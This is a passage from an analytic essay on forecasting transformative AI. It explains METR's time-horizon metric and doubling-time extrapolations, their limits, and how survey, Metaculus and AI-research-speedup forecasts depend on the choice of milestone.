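Most recent forecasts use measurements of AI systems in place of biology. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. We can write the curve as:

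chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% horizon.
- k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one. The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because h and k fully determine it. METR (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

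METR's original March 2025 paper reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update used more tasks and found faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

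To extrapolate, we choose a target and count the doublings needed to reach it:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting in May 2026, a system would reach it on these dates:

| Doubling time | One-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2028 |
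| 7 months | Mid-2030 |

These dates are only as reliable as the choice of target horizon. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used horizons to forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, after seeing an impressive new model, he had lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would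 be enough.

### What a time horizon assumes about likeness

A time horizon uses the time a task takes people to measure how difficult it is for AI. This makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, so the measure depends on a likeness in behaviour, regardless of how the AI system works.

That is roughly true, with exceptions. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently decided most of these outcomes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI.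 Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide such differences in how hard progress was.

The growth rate seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that error would shift a forecast by about five months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

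The larger problem is that the tasks leave out much of what most jobs involve. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Nearly all its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored that way. The human times are also closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. The agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests.

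Companies have begun to publish figures on real work, and these are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates put the 50% horizon inside OpenAI at around two or three hours, compared with 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

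Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with extrapolations of METR's trend. He finds that the extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If it stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 20 months later than METR's trend predicts. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the delay will be longer and the trend itself will be misleading. His argument is a good reason to distrust dates taken straight from the chart, though a few months of internal data from two companies are a weak basis for a different long-term trend, especially since OpenAI's success rates on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

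METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to try to measure more of what was missing (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

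These results bear on q. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Choices of research question are harder to reward because it may take months to find out whether they were good. If judgement improves as models get better at checkable work, continued development will be enough. Otherwise, someone will need to find a new way to teach it.

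### Dates from people who expect a missing ingredient

People who think current systems lack something essential don't all have long timelines. Kahn reported in January 2026 that Hassabis gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within the decade but doubted it would come from systems built exactly like today's. In our model, someone with p at 0.9, q at 0.2 and a at 0.7 reaches 50% only if b is about 0.42, so they would have to expect researchers to find the missing pieces quickly. The head of a large laboratory could reasonably believe this, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

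In June 2025, Patel, who thinks the main obstacle is that models can't learn on the job, thought it about even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. This milestone is more demanding than good performance on a fixed list of tasks, and its definition includes a human-like ability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel was among the forecasters who revised their timelines in November 2026.

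If language models get most of their ability from human writing, as Byrnes believes, their measured progress can mislead us about how much remains to be discovered. Their abilities are real, but they needn't mean that developers are close to a system that could have invented the ideas in that writing. Biology offers a similar case. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome from synthesised DNA and put it into a cell, which lived and divided. They had copied nearly all of the genome from a natural bacterium, so the living cell showed little about how close biologists were to designing one themselves.

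This argument is a good reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't support any particular date. It would have applied equally well in 2020, when the same measurements were much lower, and it will apply until someone builds the system. To forecast a long delay, a sceptic needs to say which ability will stay poor and for how long. Karnofsky complained that critics of language models had a weak record at this. METR's tests of judgement now give sceptics a clear way to make such predictions.

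### How the milestone moves the date

Forecasters may agree about how AI works and still give different dates because they are forecasting different things. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same:

- *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
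- *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, as VentureBeat reported, while the date for full automation of all occupations was 2116.

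The change of wording moved the date by 69 years. By comparison, the forecast for all tasks had moved only 13 years earlier in the 14 months since the previous survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 69-year difference is too large, in a survey of this size, to be explained by different participants answering each question. Slow adoption can't explain it either, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers would choose. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a result, while "occupation" makes them think of a person, with all that person's judgement and experience. If so, some researchers have long timelines because they imagine replacing a human being, and the task claim can affect a forecast without anyone stating it.

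The forecasting website Metaculus explicitly includes human-likeness in its criteria for general AI. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well at school mathematics and a test of language understanding, and make progress in an old video game. Its question about the "first general AI system" has a longer and harder Turing test and also requires the system to assemble a model car. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weaker milestone in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032. An AI that did nothing to hide that it was a machine would fail both Turing tests, so it could transform the economy without meeting either milestone.

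*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. This is a strict test, because AI that fails at even a few of these occupations doesn't qualify. In the growth models discussed earlier, such AI could still raise output enormously, so transformative AI might come well before this kind of AGI.

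### Forecasts since November 2026

The latest forecasts mostly concern AI that does AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

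Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

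| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
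| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which give similar dates. A straight-line projection of research taste reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027, and projecting the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. But the methods aren't independent, because they all rely on the assumption that the ability AI still lacks will keep improving along with the abilities forecasters can measure, which amounts to a high q. Designing a useful test takes research taste, and METR's staff rejected every test that the models designed for them. Those results came out after Lifland and colleagues published.

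The evidence behind the November forecasts is also hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for much more and better evidence. Her earlier forecast was based on the size of the brain. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

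We also lean towards a lower probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than Lifland and colleagues give, because their forecast depends heavily on research taste and the direct tests of judgement are discouraging. But we wouldn't put it near zero, because the people who doubt that AI can acquire taste have no measured trend of their own, and models have often acquired abilities soon after someone found a way to test for them. Even if such a researcher arrived that year, it would have to speed up work outside AI before it was transformative.
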